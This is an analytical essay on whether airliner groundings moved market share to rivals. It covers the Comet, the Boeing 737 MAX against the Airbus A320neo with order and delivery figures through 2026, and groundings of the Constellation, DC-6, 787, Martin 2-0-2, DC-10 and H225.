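People at the time expected something like this. Air & Space magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that nobody expected American jetliners to carry passengers before 1957. Duncan Sandys, the supply minister, told Churchill that Britain's future "as a great nation" might depend to a considerable extent on seizing the opportunity. Bright gives Boeing most of the credit for its own success, but also thinks Britain's strategy of using government money to take an early technical lead was basically sound. The same programme produced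 the Vickers Viscount, a British airliner with turbine-driven propellers. Vickers built 438 and won a strong foothold in the United States, so airlines were clearly willing to buy British aircraft.

Money is the weak point in the case for a British rival to the 707. In 1954 de Havilland had orders and options for only 144 aircraft. Bright puts the break-even point for American airliners just after the war at 200 to 350. De Havilland's costs were different and more orders might have come, but it would be optimistic to assume that the Comet 2 and 3 would have made large profits by the time work on a successor had to begin. The Royal Air Force was not going to order hundreds of jet tankers, and BOAC needed only fifteen large jets for the Atlantic, against Pan Am's 45. A British rival would therefore have depended on exports from the start.

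Washington might have obstructed those exports. The Comet 2 and 3 used the Avon engine, and American officials feared that Soviet agents would obtain one from a foreign airline and copy it for bombers. The Soviets had already copied British engines sold to Moscow in 1946–47. A US negotiator privately admitted that the American aircraft industry was also pressing for restrictions. Churchill's cabinet decided in 1954 to go ahead with exports anyway. American officials were preparing to take their complaint to Congress when the Comets crashed, so the two governments never settled the dispute.

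A successful de Havilland might also not have built the right aircraft in time. Bright describes how strong sales of propeller airliners misled both Douglas and Lockheed about how soon jets would replace them. In Britain, the Viscount's success encouraged the industry to put its effort into the larger Britannia, another turboprop, which sold only 80. With a full order book for 76-seat Comets, de Havilland might have kept stretching the Comet.

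American manufacturers would also have responded if the Comet had kept flying. The crashes seemed to confirm Douglas's decision to stay with propellers, and the company took 200 orders for piston-engined airliners in the first half of 1955. If Pan Am had been flying Comet 3s by then, other American airlines would have wanted jets urgently, and both Boeing and Douglas might have launched theirs sooner. The grounding may therefore have eased the pressure on the Comet's rivals to catch up.

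### Douglas lost without a grounding

A leading manufacturer could fall behind without a regulator stopping it, as Douglas did. Bright writes that Douglas once dominated the airliner business more thoroughly than Ford did the car industry. Its engineers began studying jets in 1952, the year Boeing started its prototype, but the company would not risk building one. It hoped to win the tanker contract first, and it announced the DC-8 only in June 1955, after Boeing had the tanker order.

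Donald Douglas, the founder, defended the delay by saying that "the race is not always to the swiftest nor the first to start". He had precedents from the 1930s, when Boeing built the first modern airliner, the 247, and then the first American four-engined one, the Stratoliner. Douglas learned from each and responded with a better airliner, first the DC-3 and then the DC-4. Boeing lost its lead both times, so a head start in airliners was evidently fragile even without a grounding.

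This time Douglas could not improve much on what Boeing had built. Early orders were close, but Boeing then adapted its aircraft more readily. It widened the 707's cabin when American Airlines insisted, and it offered versions of different lengths, while Douglas offered only one length until 1965. United, a major DC-8 customer, bought Boeing's shorter 720 for its medium-range routes. When McDonnell, a maker of military aircraft, took over Douglas after its 1966 financial crisis, Douglas had still not recovered the cost of developing the DC-8.

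So Boeing could beat an established leader without a halt, and there is little reason to think an ungrounded de Havilland, with less money and a smaller home market, would have done better than Douglas. But Douglas still built 556 DC-8s and remained the second-largest maker of jetliners, whereas de Havilland sold a few dozen Comet 4s and then ceased to be a serious competitor. Size explains much of that difference, and the four lost years probably explain some of it too.

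Bright comes closest to a historian's verdict on the 1950s. He gives four main reasons for Boeing's success: Allen's financing, a better grasp of the technology, hard selling, and competitors who overrated propellers. He does not include the Comet's grounding, although he says the Comet's lead had gone by the time investigators found the fault. The two judgements are compatible. The grounding clearly deprived de Havilland of more than four years as the only Western maker with a jetliner in service, and it may have kept Britain from a lasting second place, which Douglas came to hold. But Boeing was the likelier winner even without the grounding. Britain could possibly have held first place in 1963, but de Havilland would have needed a jet the size of the 707 by about 1960, with no tanker order to pay for the tools and most of its customers abroad.

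## Whether the 737 MAX grounding moved the market to Airbus

When the Comet was grounded in 1954, no other company had a jet airliner to sell, but airlines had a close substitute for the Boeing 737 MAX when it was grounded in 2019. The Airbus A320neo carries about as many passengers over similar distances, and Airbus was already delivering more than one a day. Boeing and Airbus built nearly all of the world's large airliners, so an airline that gave up on the MAX had one obvious alternative. This makes the MAX grounding a strong test of whether a grounding can move a market.

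Airbus has delivered more aircraft than Boeing in every full year since the grounding began. The grounding explains almost all of Airbus's lead in 2019 but much less of its lead in 2025, because a pandemic, another accident and a strike came in between, and Airbus already had the longer order book before the grounding.

### Twenty months out of service

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it back up. Within days of the second crash, regulators had grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

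The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, after Boeing rewrote the software. Brazil, Canada and the EU had done the same by the end of January 2021. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Boeing (2021) still listed the global return to service as work in progress eleven months after the FAA's decision.

Boeing kept building the MAX during the first months of the grounding, but cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 in April 2019. By January 2020 it had about 400 finished aircraft in storage, and it shut the production line until late May.

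In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it about $18.6 billion: $8.3 billion to compensate airlines, $6.3 billion from building later aircraft more slowly, and $4 billion from shutting down production and gradually restarting it. The estimate was made before the pandemic and did not include lost sales.

### Orders and deliveries since 2018

| | Airbus net orders | Boeing net orders | Airbus deliveries | Boeing deliveries | Airbus backlog | Boeing backlog | Airbus share of deliveries |
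|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 747 | 893 | 800 | 806 | 7,577 | 5,873 | 50% |
| 2019 | 768 | −87 | 863 | 380 | 7,482 | 5,406 | 69% |
| 2020 | 268 | −1,194 | 566 | 157 | 7,184 | 4,055 | 78% |
| 2021 | 507 | 535 | 611 | 340 | 7,082 | 4,250 | 64% |
| 2022 | 820 | 808 | 661 | 480 | 7,239 | 4,578 | 58% |
| 2023 | 2,094 | 1,576 | 735 | 528 | 8,598 | 5,626 | 58% |
| 2024 | 826 | 279 | 766 | 348 | 8,658 | 5,557 | 69% |
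| 2025 | 889 | 1,173 | 793 | 600 | 8,754 | 6,130 | 57% |
| 2026, to September | 1,105 | 686 | 547 | 475 | 9,310 | over 6,300 | 54% |

Boeing's order figures include adjustments under an accounting standard called ASC 606 (Boeing, 2026). In 2020, cancellations and changes to existing contracts outnumbered new orders by 471. Boeing then removed roughly 720 more orders that it doubted it would fill. Its first count for the year was −1,026, but the −1,194 in the table fits its later backlogs. Some of the doubtful orders returned to the count in later years, so the table overstates both Boeing's collapse and its recovery.

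Press totals for 2026 don't all agree. *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (Orient Aviation, 2026) gives 524 Boeing deliveries for the first nine months, but Boeing's quarterly figures of 143, 171 and 161 add up to 475. *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (Catchpole, 2026) shows that the higher number includes October. For Airbus, *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December to meet 2026 target* (Corry, 2026) gives only an estimate of 704 to 711 deliveries through November. The table therefore stops at September, the last month for which both makers have published full quarterly results.

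### The case that Airbus won

Boeing delivered six more aircraft than Airbus in 2018 but 483 fewer in 2019. Before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing had told investors to expect about 900 deliveries in 2019, and Airbus had forecast 880 to 890. Without the grounding, Boeing would probably have kept its narrow lead for at least another year, so this is a clear case of a halt allowing a rival to overtake the leader.

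Customers also cancelled more MAXs than they ordered in 2019, and far more in 2020. AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, later recalled "the dark days of 1,000 MAX cancellations". Airbus launched the A321XLR, a long-range version of its largest single-aisle airliner, at the Paris Air Show in June 2019. In early 2020 Boeing shelved a new aircraft it had been planning for roughly the same routes.

From 2019 to 2025 Airbus delivered 4,995 aircraft and Boeing 2,833. Airliners usually fly for 20 years or more, and an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on one maker's aircraft has a reason to buy more from that maker. On this argument, Airbus's 2,162 extra deliveries will keep bringing it orders long after the grounding.

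Another lasting effect was the delay to versions of the MAX that had not yet entered service in 2019. Boeing launched the MAX 10, its largest, in 2017 to compete with the A321neo, and planned to deliver it from 2020. According to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026*, the smaller MAX 7 received certification in the third quarter of 2026 and the MAX 10 in October. Boeing (2026) expects to deliver the first of each in 2027. After the crashes, Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft and the FAA examined Boeing's work more closely, so at least part of the MAX 10's seven-year delay follows from the same events as the grounding. Throughout the delay, Airbus has sold the A321neo without a full-size competitor in service.

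This last argument is good but easy to overstate, because the A321neo was already outselling the largest MAX versions before 2019. Boeing launched the MAX 10 in response, and the delay made an existing weakness last longer.

### What the airlines said

The airlines that left Boeing had varied reasons, and only some of them had to do with safety.

Garuda Indonesia came closest to the popular picture of airlines leaving the MAX for Airbus. In March 2019, less than two weeks after the Ethiopian crash, it asked to cancel 49 MAXs because its passengers had lost trust in the aircraft. But it talked about exchanging them for other Boeing models, so the cancellation would not necessarily have led to a sale for Airbus.

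Flyadeal, a Saudi low-cost airline, did go to Airbus. It had agreed in December 2018 to take 30 MAXs, with options on 20 more, but had not signed a final contract. In July 2019 it dropped the plan, and its parent group bought 30 A320neos for it instead. Boeing attributed the decision to the airline's schedule. The grounding moved this business from Boeing to Airbus, but the switch was fairly easy because Flyadeal had no Boeing fleet to replace. It already flew older A320s, so staying with Airbus also spared it the expense of running two types.

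Norwegian Air Shuttle cancelled its remaining 92 MAXs in June 2020 and sued Boeing over its losses from the grounding. By then the pandemic had nearly bankrupted the airline, which could hardly have paid for 92 new aircraft of any make. But in May 2022 it agreed to buy 50 MAXs, and Boeing (2025) lists another 30 for Norwegian among its orders for the third quarter of 2025.

Boeing's most painful loss may have been Qantas, which chose Airbus in December 2021 to replace its ageing 737s. The MAX had been back in service in the United States for a year, so availability was no longer the problem. Qantas pointed out that its low-cost subsidiary Jetstar already had more than 100 A320neo-family aircraft on order, and combining the two orders would give the group more flexibility. An airline could have chosen Airbus for those reasons without any grounding, though the grounding can't have helped Boeing's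 bid.

Other airlines chose the MAX while it was still grounded. In June 2019 IAG, the owner of British Airways, signed a letter of intent for 200 of them. Its short-haul airlines flew mostly Airbus aircraft, and it wanted two suppliers competing for its business. The letter was not a firm order, and the contract IAG signed in 2022 was for 50 aircraft, with options on 100 more. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, after the FAA had cleared the MAX but before European regulators had, and cited the aircraft's lower fuel use and additional seats. It presumably also got a very good price. Boeing (2023) records another Ryanair order for 150 aircraft, all MAX 10s.

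A few early promises to Boeing never became firm orders. One was a letter of intent for 30 MAXs that Air Astana of Kazakhstan signed in November 2019, during the grounding. In 2026 the airline bought 25 A320neo-family aircraft, according to Airbus' *Our key figures* (2026).

These cases are a small sample, and airlines have commercial reasons for what they say in public. An airline negotiating compensation from Boeing might exaggerate its loss of confidence, and an airline getting a discount would understate it. Even so, airlines seldom gave fear of the aircraft as the reason, and mentioned delivery dates, price and the aircraft they already owned much more often.

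### Airbus had almost nothing left to sell

Airbus could not take over Boeing's customers in 2019 because it had already promised its aircraft to other customers. At the end of 2018 it had orders for 7,577 aircraft, more than nine years of production at that year's rate. Airlines that wanted an A320neo could find few open delivery slots before about 2024.

Airbus's deliveries of A320-family aircraft rose by less than 3% in 2019, the year the MAX was grounded, from 626 (Airbus, 2019) to 642. Its total deliveries rose by 63, but most of that increase came from the small A220 and the long-haul A350, neither of which was the MAX's main competitor. Airbus missed its original delivery forecast for the year because it was struggling to build the more complicated versions of the A321.

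Airbus's 483-aircraft lead in 2019 came mostly from the fall in Boeing's deliveries. Between 2018 and 2019, the difference between the two makers' deliveries moved by 489 aircraft in Airbus's favour. Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft, while deliveries of the A320 family rose by only 16.

Airbus's net orders for 2019 likewise show little sign that airlines were leaving the MAX for Airbus in large numbers. Airbus (2020) reported 768 net orders, just 21 more than the year before. It signed 1,131 new orders but lost 363 to cancellations.

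The A320neo was also ahead of the MAX before the grounding. Airbus launched it in December 2010, about eight months before Boeing committed to the MAX, and by early 2019 it had sold roughly 6,500, against 5,000 for the MAX. Boeing won more net orders in 2018, 893 to 747, but Airbus still had the largest backlog in the industry (Aviation Today, 2019). Airbus held 56% of the two makers' combined backlog at that point, about the same as the A320neo's share of sales against the MAX.

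If neither crash had happened and each maker had worked through its existing orders at the same speed, Airbus would still have ended up with about 56% of deliveries, close to the 57% it had in 2025.

Boeing and Airbus might not have worked through their order queues at the same speed. In 2018 Boeing delivered more aircraft from a shorter queue, and it planned to build 57 narrowbodies a month by the end of 2019. If it had kept delivering faster than Airbus, it could have led on deliveries for some years while its queue shrank relative to Airbus's. But it would have needed to win more orders than Airbus to stay ahead permanently.

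Airbus is still limited by how many aircraft it can build. It delivered 607 A320-family aircraft in 2025, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 793 aircraft deliveries, 1000 orders and record backlog for 2025* (2026). That was 19 fewer than in 2018. Airbus (2026) blamed "significant Pratt & Whitney engine shortages" for holding back its plans. It now hopes to build 70 to 75 A320-family aircraft a month by the end of 2027, eight years after the MAX was grounded. At the end of February 2026, its customers were waiting for 7,655 single-aisle aircraft, nearly eleven years of single-aisle deliveries at the 2025 rate.

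An airline that wanted to punish Boeing by switching to Airbus had to wait, while about 400 finished MAXs sat in storage.

### The pandemic, and a right to cancel

Covid-19 arrived a year into the grounding, which makes 2020 the hardest year to interpret. Airlines had few passengers and little money. Airbus had no grounded aircraft, but its deliveries still fell 34% to 566, according to Airbus (2021), and its net orders fell by almost two-thirds.

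Cancellations in 2020 give some idea of the grounding's effect. Airbus lost 115 orders (383 new orders minus a net total of 268). Boeing lost 655, most of them for the MAX. Both companies' customers faced the same collapse in travel, so the pandemic alone cannot explain why Boeing lost almost six times as many.

The contracts explain much of the difference. A buyer can generally cancel an aircraft order without penalty once delivery is more than a year late. By March 2020 the grounding had lasted a year and deliveries had begun to pass that limit, just as the pandemic left airlines short of cash. An airline with an A320neo on order had to negotiate a delay or lose its deposit, while an airline with a late MAX could cancel and ask for its money back. Many of the cancellations therefore required both the grounding and the pandemic, because most airlines would probably have waited for their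 aircraft if they had not needed the cash.

The pandemic also limited what Airbus could gain. Airbus cut A320 production from about 60 a month to 40 in April 2020, and its suppliers laid off workers they later found difficult to replace. If it had built more than 60 a month, as it was planning to in 2019, it would have had several hundred more aircraft to offer Boeing's unhappy customers by 2023. So the pandemic probably increased Boeing's losses and reduced Airbus's gains, and it isn't obvious which effect on market share was bigger.

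Manufacturing defects in the 787, Boeing's long-haul aircraft, also reduced the company's deliveries in 2021 and 2022. Boeing stopped delivering the 787 for much of that period, and delivered 14 in 2021, compared with 158 in 2019. AviTrader (2021) reported that Boeing was building only about two 787s a month and expected the slow production and repairs to cost about $1 billion. Deliveries resumed in August 2022, according to RTTNews' *Boeing Q3 loss sharply widens results misses estimates*. The MAX grounding had no direct connection with the 787's problems, except that regulators were now less willing to rely on Boeing's assurances.

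By then customers were coming back to the MAX. In 2021, the first full year after the FAA's clearance, Boeing signed 909 orders before cancellations, more than Airbus's 771. In 2022 their net orders differed by only 12. Airbus pulled well ahead in 2023 with a record 2,094, but Boeing's 1,576 was also far above its total in any earlier year since the crashes.

### The door plug and the production limit

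On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s for about three weeks and barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month.

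The 2024 grounding was too short to matter much, but the problems behind it had a larger effect. Boeing slowed its production lines to fix its quality controls, and then a machinists' strike shut the lines from September to November. Boeing (2025) reported 348 deliveries for 2024, down from 528 the year before, and 279 net orders. Airbus's share of deliveries rose from 58% back to 69%, its level in the first year of the earlier MAX grounding.

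The FAA's limit of 38 aircraft a month can't have been the main constraint on Boeing's output in 2024, though people often blame it for that year's weak numbers. The limit allowed 456 aircraft a year, and Boeing delivered only 265 narrowbodies. It mattered more in 2025, when Boeing delivered 447. The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month that October, and in 2026 Boeing began moving towards 47.

The aftermath of the door plug accident may account for up to six percentage points of Airbus's share of deliveries in 2025. Less than three months before the accident, Boeing (2023) planned to reach 50 narrowbodies a month in 2025 or 2026. At that rate for all of 2025, it would have delivered 600 instead of 447, and Airbus's share of all deliveries would have been 51% instead of 57%. This calculation is generous to Boeing, which has a long record of missing its production targets. It still misses them,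 even though the limit no longer constrains production. In October 2026, Catchpole reported, Boeing expected to fall short of its target of about 500 narrowbodies for the year because it could not make enough wings.

Boeing lost some business because of the door plug accident. United Airlines had ordered 277 MAX 10s and, in January 2024, took them out of its fleet plans because nobody could say when the FAA would certify them. It changed some of the orders to MAX 9s and arranged to lease A321neos. The certification delay had begun years before the accident but now looked likely to get worse.

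It is debatable whether this was part of the effect of the 2019 grounding. The door plug had nothing to do with the software that caused the crashes. But the grounding and the pandemic had led Boeing to shut its factory and lose experienced workers, and less experienced staff may make more mistakes. Boeing's critics would reply that poor management caused both the crashes and the missing bolts, in which case the crashes did not lead to the missing bolts. Their explanation seems at least as plausible, since the 787 also had defects, though it was a separate programme with a different factory and different problems.

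### Five years after the MAX returned

The five-year mark fell in November 2025, so figures for the whole of 2025 are the natural ones to use.

Airbus led that year in deliveries and backlog, while Boeing led in net orders. Manufacturing Dive called this Boeing's first win on orders since 2018, although Boeing had also led in gross orders in 2021. Airbus was ahead again in the first nine months of 2026, with 1,105 net orders to Boeing's 686.

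Backlog is the easiest measure to judge. Airbus had the larger backlog before the grounding and still does, so the lead did not pass from Boeing to Airbus. Airbus's share of the two companies' combined backlog rose from 56% at the end of 2018 to 59% at the end of 2025, but that small rise may be partly an effect of accounting. If we include the orders Boeing has set aside as doubtful, Boeing had about 6,700 aircraft on order at the end of 2025, and Airbus's share was 57%.

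Orders shifted to Airbus, but only temporarily. Boeing won more orders than Airbus in 2018, then lost more orders than it won in the next two years. From 2021 to 2025, after the MAX had returned, Airbus took 54% of the two makers' net orders. Its share of gross orders, which leave out Boeing's accounting adjustments, was almost the same. That 54% is slightly below the 56% of the backlog that Airbus held before the grounding, which suggests that airlines had not turned away from Boeing for good. Leasing companies, which need aircraft that many airlines will want, are buying from both makers. In October 2026 Avolon ordered 140 MAXs as well as its 75 A320neos.

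Deliveries are where the case for a durable transfer is strongest. Boeing led by a hair in 2018, Airbus overtook it because of the grounding, and Airbus was still ahead seven years later. Its share of deliveries rose from 50% to 57%. The change is larger among narrowbodies:

| Airbus share of deliveries | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All aircraft | 50% | 57% |
| A320 family against 737 | 52% | 58% |
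| The same, with the A220 | 53% | 61% |
| Long-haul aircraft | 41% | 38% |

Boeing gained share in long-haul aircraft, where neither maker had a grounded type in 2019. This is consistent with the trouble with the MAX, rather than a general decline at Boeing, having shifted the market. But Airbus delivered fewer A320s in 2025 than in 2018, so its gain in narrowbody share came from the A220 and from the fall in Boeing's 737 deliveries from 580 to 447.

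About a third of the seven-point rise in Airbus's share of all deliveries came from the A220, which had little to do with the MAX. The Canadian company Bombardier designed the aircraft as the C Series, and Airbus took control of the programme in July 2018, before either crash. Airbus delivered 20 A220s in the second half of 2018 and 93 in 2025. Without them, its share would have risen five points, from 49% to 54%.

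The rest of the rise is small enough that the door plug accident and its consequences could explain all of it. If Boeing had reached even 45 narrowbodies a month in 2025, it would have delivered 93 more aircraft, and Airbus's share without the A220 would have been 50%. The 2019 grounding could still have had an effect in 2025. Without it, Boeing might have reached 57 a month years earlier and had far more aircraft in service. That can't be tested, and the pandemic would have disrupted Boeing's growth anyway.

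The result of the five-year test therefore depends mostly on how one treats 2024. If the missing bolts were a late consequence of the grounding, it is fair to say that the grounding gave Airbus a lead in deliveries that it has kept. If they were a separate failure, the lead from the grounding had mostly faded by 2023, when Airbus had 58% of deliveries, close to its share of the order book before the grounding. The second view fits the orders better. It also fits 2026 so far, with Airbus's share of deliveries down to 54% as Boeing's factories recover, even though Airbus is on course to deliver more aircraft than in 2025.

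## Other aircraft types grounded while rivals kept flying

The Comet and 737 MAX cases alone don't show how much a grounding helps rivals, because other factors could explain much of the rival's lead in both. Six other types stopped flying while competing aircraft stayed in service: the Lockheed Constellation in 1946, the Douglas DC-6 in 1947, the Martin 2-0-2 in 1948, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979, the Boeing 787 in 2013 and the Airbus H225 helicopter in 2016. The Constellation, DC-6 and 787 recovered fully. Of the other three, only the H225 seems to have lost its market mainly because of the halt.

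### The Constellation and the DC-6

Lockheed began building the civil Constellation, a fast four-engined airliner with a pressurised cabin, as soon as the Second World War ended. This gave it an eighteen-month lead over Douglas and Boeing, according to *The Jet Makers*. On 11 July 1946 a Constellation caught fire on a TWA training flight in Pennsylvania and crashed, killing five of the six crew. It was the third Constellation to catch fire and crash-land in ten months, by *Time* magazine's count. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, a forerunner of the FAA, grounded the type, at first for 30 days.

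Lockheed's prospects looked poor for a few weeks. The head of the pilots' union said that most Constellation pilots considered the aircraft unsafe for airline use. *The Jet Makers* records that Convair, another American manufacturer, dropped merger talks with Lockheed, partly because the grounding made it doubt Lockheed's future. But the fault turned out to be small. Aviation Week (1946) reported that the government's safety chief had cleared the structure, flight controls and engines, and had blamed electrical connections in a bulkhead. The Constellation returned to service on 23 August, six weeks after the grounding.

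The DC-6 later became the Constellation's main competitor, but Douglas did not deliver one to an airline until November 1946. The rival already in service was the older DC-4. Of 256 aircraft that airlines received in the spring of 1946, 146 were military DC-4s converted for passengers. The DC-4 was slower than the Constellation and had no pressurised cabin, so a six-week halt gave airlines little reason to commit to it.

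Airlines grounded the DC-6 the following year. A United Airlines DC-6 caught fire and crashed in Utah on 24 October 1947, killing all 52 people on board. On 11 November an American Airlines DC-6 also caught fire but landed safely in New Mexico. Eleven hours later American grounded its 35 DC-6s, and United then grounded its 34. Time magazine called it the first grounding of a whole airliner type without a government order. Donald Douglas, whose company built the aircraft, agreed with the decision.

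Fuel overflowing from a tank vent had entered an air intake near the cabin heater. Douglas moved the vents and made other changes, and the first DC-6s returned in March 1948, after four months. Time put Douglas's modification costs at more than $3 million, about a fifth of what the company had spent developing and testing the aircraft. The airlines lost an estimated $12 million. Lockheed's Constellations flew throughout, so Lockheed had four months to win over Douglas's customers.

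Lockheed didn't win over the important DC-6 customers. American and United had chosen the DC-6 before either aircraft was grounded, because Howard Hughes, who controlled TWA, had imposed conditions on Lockheed that kept the Constellation from TWA's main competitors. Both airlines were still flying the DC-6 in April 1949, as were Delta, National and Braniff. Five years after the DC-6 returned to service, Douglas still sold more airliners than Lockheed. Lockheed also did well, and *The Jet Makers* credits it with a much stronger market position than it had in the 1930s. Neither company seems to have gained much from the other's grounding.

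### The Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 had been in service for little more than a year when its lithium-ion batteries began to overheat. One caught fire on a parked Japan Airlines aircraft in Boston on 7 January 2013, and another forced an All Nippon Airways flight to make an emergency landing nine days later. Nobody died. The FAA grounded the type on 16 January, and other regulators followed, halting all 50 that Boeing had delivered.

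Investigators never established what had started the short circuits inside the batteries, so Boeing designed for the possibility that they would happen again. It put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA accepted the redesign in April, and Ethiopian Airlines resumed passenger flights on the 27th, a little over three months after the grounding.

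Airbus had two competing aircraft on sale. The A330 was in service but was an older design that used more fuel. The A350 was a closer match, but Airbus did not deliver the first one until December 2014, so a 787 customer who switched would have waited much longer than the three months the 787 was grounded.

Boeing had about 800 unfilled orders for the 787 when the grounding began. In 2013 it won 182 net orders for the type, the most since 2007. More than half of these came when Boeing launched a longer version, the 787-10, at the Paris Air Show in June, so the total partly reflects demand for a new model. Deliveries rose from 46 in 2012 to 65 in 2013 despite the halt.

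In October 2013 Japan Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer one of whose 787s had caught fire in Boston, ordered 31 Airbus A350s. The order looked like a consequence of the grounding, but the airline said the 787's problems had not influenced its choice. That is plausible, because it was replacing its larger 777s and Boeing's successor to the 777 was still years away.

In 2018, five years after the 787 returned to service, Boeing delivered 145 of them. That was three more than Airbus's combined deliveries of the two aircraft that might have replaced it, the A350 (93) and the A330 (49).

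### The Martin 2-0-2 and the Convair 240

After World War II, Martin and Convair both wanted to build the replacement for the DC-3, the twin-engined Douglas that most American airlines flew. Martin thought it could sell 700 of its 2-0-2s. The contest was close at first. When American Airlines ordered 100 Convair 240s, Time magazine reported 105 orders for the 2-0-2.

On 29 August 1948 a Northwest Airlines Martin 2-0-2 lost a wing in a thunderstorm near Winona, Minnesota, and all 37 people on board died. Investigators found metal fatigue in a wing fitting, the same kind of damage that destroyed the Comets less than six years later. Another 2-0-2 broke a wing spar in the same storm but landed safely. Martin strengthened the wings. The length of the grounding is uncertain, but it was under eight months, because Time reported in April 1949 that Northwest was flying a fleet of 24.

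Convair then dominated the market for twin-engined airliners. It built around 1,100 aircraft in the 240 family, while Martin built 47 of the 2-0-2. Ed Coates Aircraft Photos' *Northwest Airlines Martin 2-0-2 NX93047 (c/n 9158)* attributes Convair's dominance to the grounding, after which "whatever lead Martin may have had" disappeared. It adds that United Airlines withdrew its order for the more advanced Martin 3-0-3.

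The dates don't support this. United had ordered fifty 3-0-3s and put $1 million into developing the aircraft, but it cancelled the order soon after the first flight in July 1947, according to All-Aero's *Martin 303* (2025). Martin abandoned the 3-0-3 that December, with a reported loss of more than $15 million. The company also needed a government loan that year to avoid failing. All of this happened before the Winona crash.

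Martin's main problem was the 2-0-2 itself. The company had started production without building a prototype, hoping to beat Convair to market. It did so in 1947 but then had to make expensive changes on the production line. *Notes on Martin Manufacturing Methods* (1949), an article in a British engineering journal, praised the finished aircraft but called the method an experiment "not likely to be repeated". Passengers disliked the plain, unpressurised cabin, and the 2-0-2 cost more to run than its competitors. Martin's contracts let airlines cancel without penalty, and most did as deliveries slipped. The Convair 240 had a pressurised cabin, and American was flying it by the time of the crash.

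Both makers also had to compete with the US government, which was selling about 4,000 surplus military DC-3s. Even after conversion, a DC-3 cost about half as much as a new Martin or Convair, so some of the lost 2-0-2 orders probably went to neither company.

The grounding does not appear to have turned airlines against Martin. Eastern ordered 60 of its next airliner, the 4-0-4, a pressurised successor with a new wing structure, and TWA ordered 40. Martin delivered the first in 1951 and left the airliner business only after the Korean War had disrupted production and caused another financial crisis.

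Northwest had the worst experience with the 2-0-2, with five fatal crashes in three years. Investigators traced only the first to the wing. According to the Northwest Airlines History Center's *Aircraft*, the public turned against both the aircraft and the airline, and Northwest took only 25 of the 40 it had ordered. When it stopped flying them in March 1951, it needed aircraft immediately, so it tried to lease old DC-3s and DC-4s rather than replace them with Convairs.

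### The DC-10 and who gained from its decline

On 25 May 1979 an engine tore away from an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago. The crash killed 271 people on board and two on the ground. The FAA suspended the aircraft's type certificate on 6 June and restored it on 13 July, so the grounding lasted 37 days. Investigators found that American's mechanics had damaged the engine's pylon when they used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon together, a shortcut that McDonnell Douglas had not approved. The investigators also criticised weaknesses in the pylon's design and in the FAA's oversight.

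The DC-10 already had a bad reputation. In 1974 a cargo door had blown off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. After the Chicago crash, few airlines placed new orders. McDonnell Douglas built 386 DC-10s for civil customers by 1989, but an Air Force order for 60 tankers based on the same design did much to keep the factory open in the 1980s.

The DC-10's 37-day grounding was too short to make up for Lockheed's years of losses on the L-1011 TriStar, the rival that seemed most likely to benefit. Like the DC-10, the L-1011 was a widebody (an airliner with two aisles) with three engines, and it carried about as many passengers. Lockheed announced in December 1981 that it would stop building the L-1011. It sold only 250, about half the number it needed to break even. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, had split a market that was probably big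 enough for only one of them.

Boeing and Airbus gained instead. By July 1984, five years after the DC-10 returned, Boeing led in widebodies with the 747 and the new 767, and Airbus was selling the A300 and A310. The 767 and both Airbus models had two engines, which made them cheaper to run than a DC-10 on many routes. Fuel prices roughly doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, which increased the saving.

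Airlines had begun to choose the twin-engined aircraft before the Chicago crash. United launched the 767 in July 1978 with an order for 30. American, whose DC-10 crashed at Chicago, ordered 30 more that November in a joint announcement with Delta. Eastern, which flew the L-1011, had bought A300s in the spring of 1978. Boeing was already the largest maker of widebodies because of the 747.

The crash and grounding may still have had an effect. Economists have studied how they affected share prices and passenger choice, and McDonnell Douglas might have launched an improved DC-10 sooner if airlines had still trusted the original. It didn't launch the improved version, the MD-11, until the end of 1986, and it built 200. But sales of the L-1011, which was not grounded in 1979, also collapsed. This suggests that airlines were abandoning aircraft of that kind, whatever their safety record.

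The Lockheed Electra, a turboprop, is a useful comparison because the FAA did not ground it after two broke up in the air, in September 1959 and March 1960. Instead, the FAA made airlines fly the type more slowly until January 1961, while Lockheed strengthened the wings at a cost of about $25 million. *The Jet Makers* concludes that the Electra failed chiefly because it could not compete with jets, and less because of the crashes. So an aircraft with a dangerous fault could lose its market to better designs even when regulators let it keep flying.

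### Why the H225 did not return to oil work

In 2016 the Airbus H225 Super Puma and the American-built Sikorsky S-92 did much of the long-distance flying that carried oil workers to and from North Sea platforms. On 29 April the main rotor came off an H225 carrying workers from a Norwegian platform, and all 13 people on board died. Norway and Britain grounded the type within days, and the European regulator, EASA, extended the grounding across Europe in June. EASA lifted its order in October, but Britain and Norway did not lift theirs until July 2017, about 14 months after the accident.

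Offshore operators in the North Sea did not return the helicopter to service, even though they had done so once before. In 2012 two helicopters of the same model, then called the EC225, came down in the sea off Scotland after a gearbox shaft cracked in each. Operators stopped flying the model over water for roughly nine months, from October 2012 until the following summer, and then resumed.

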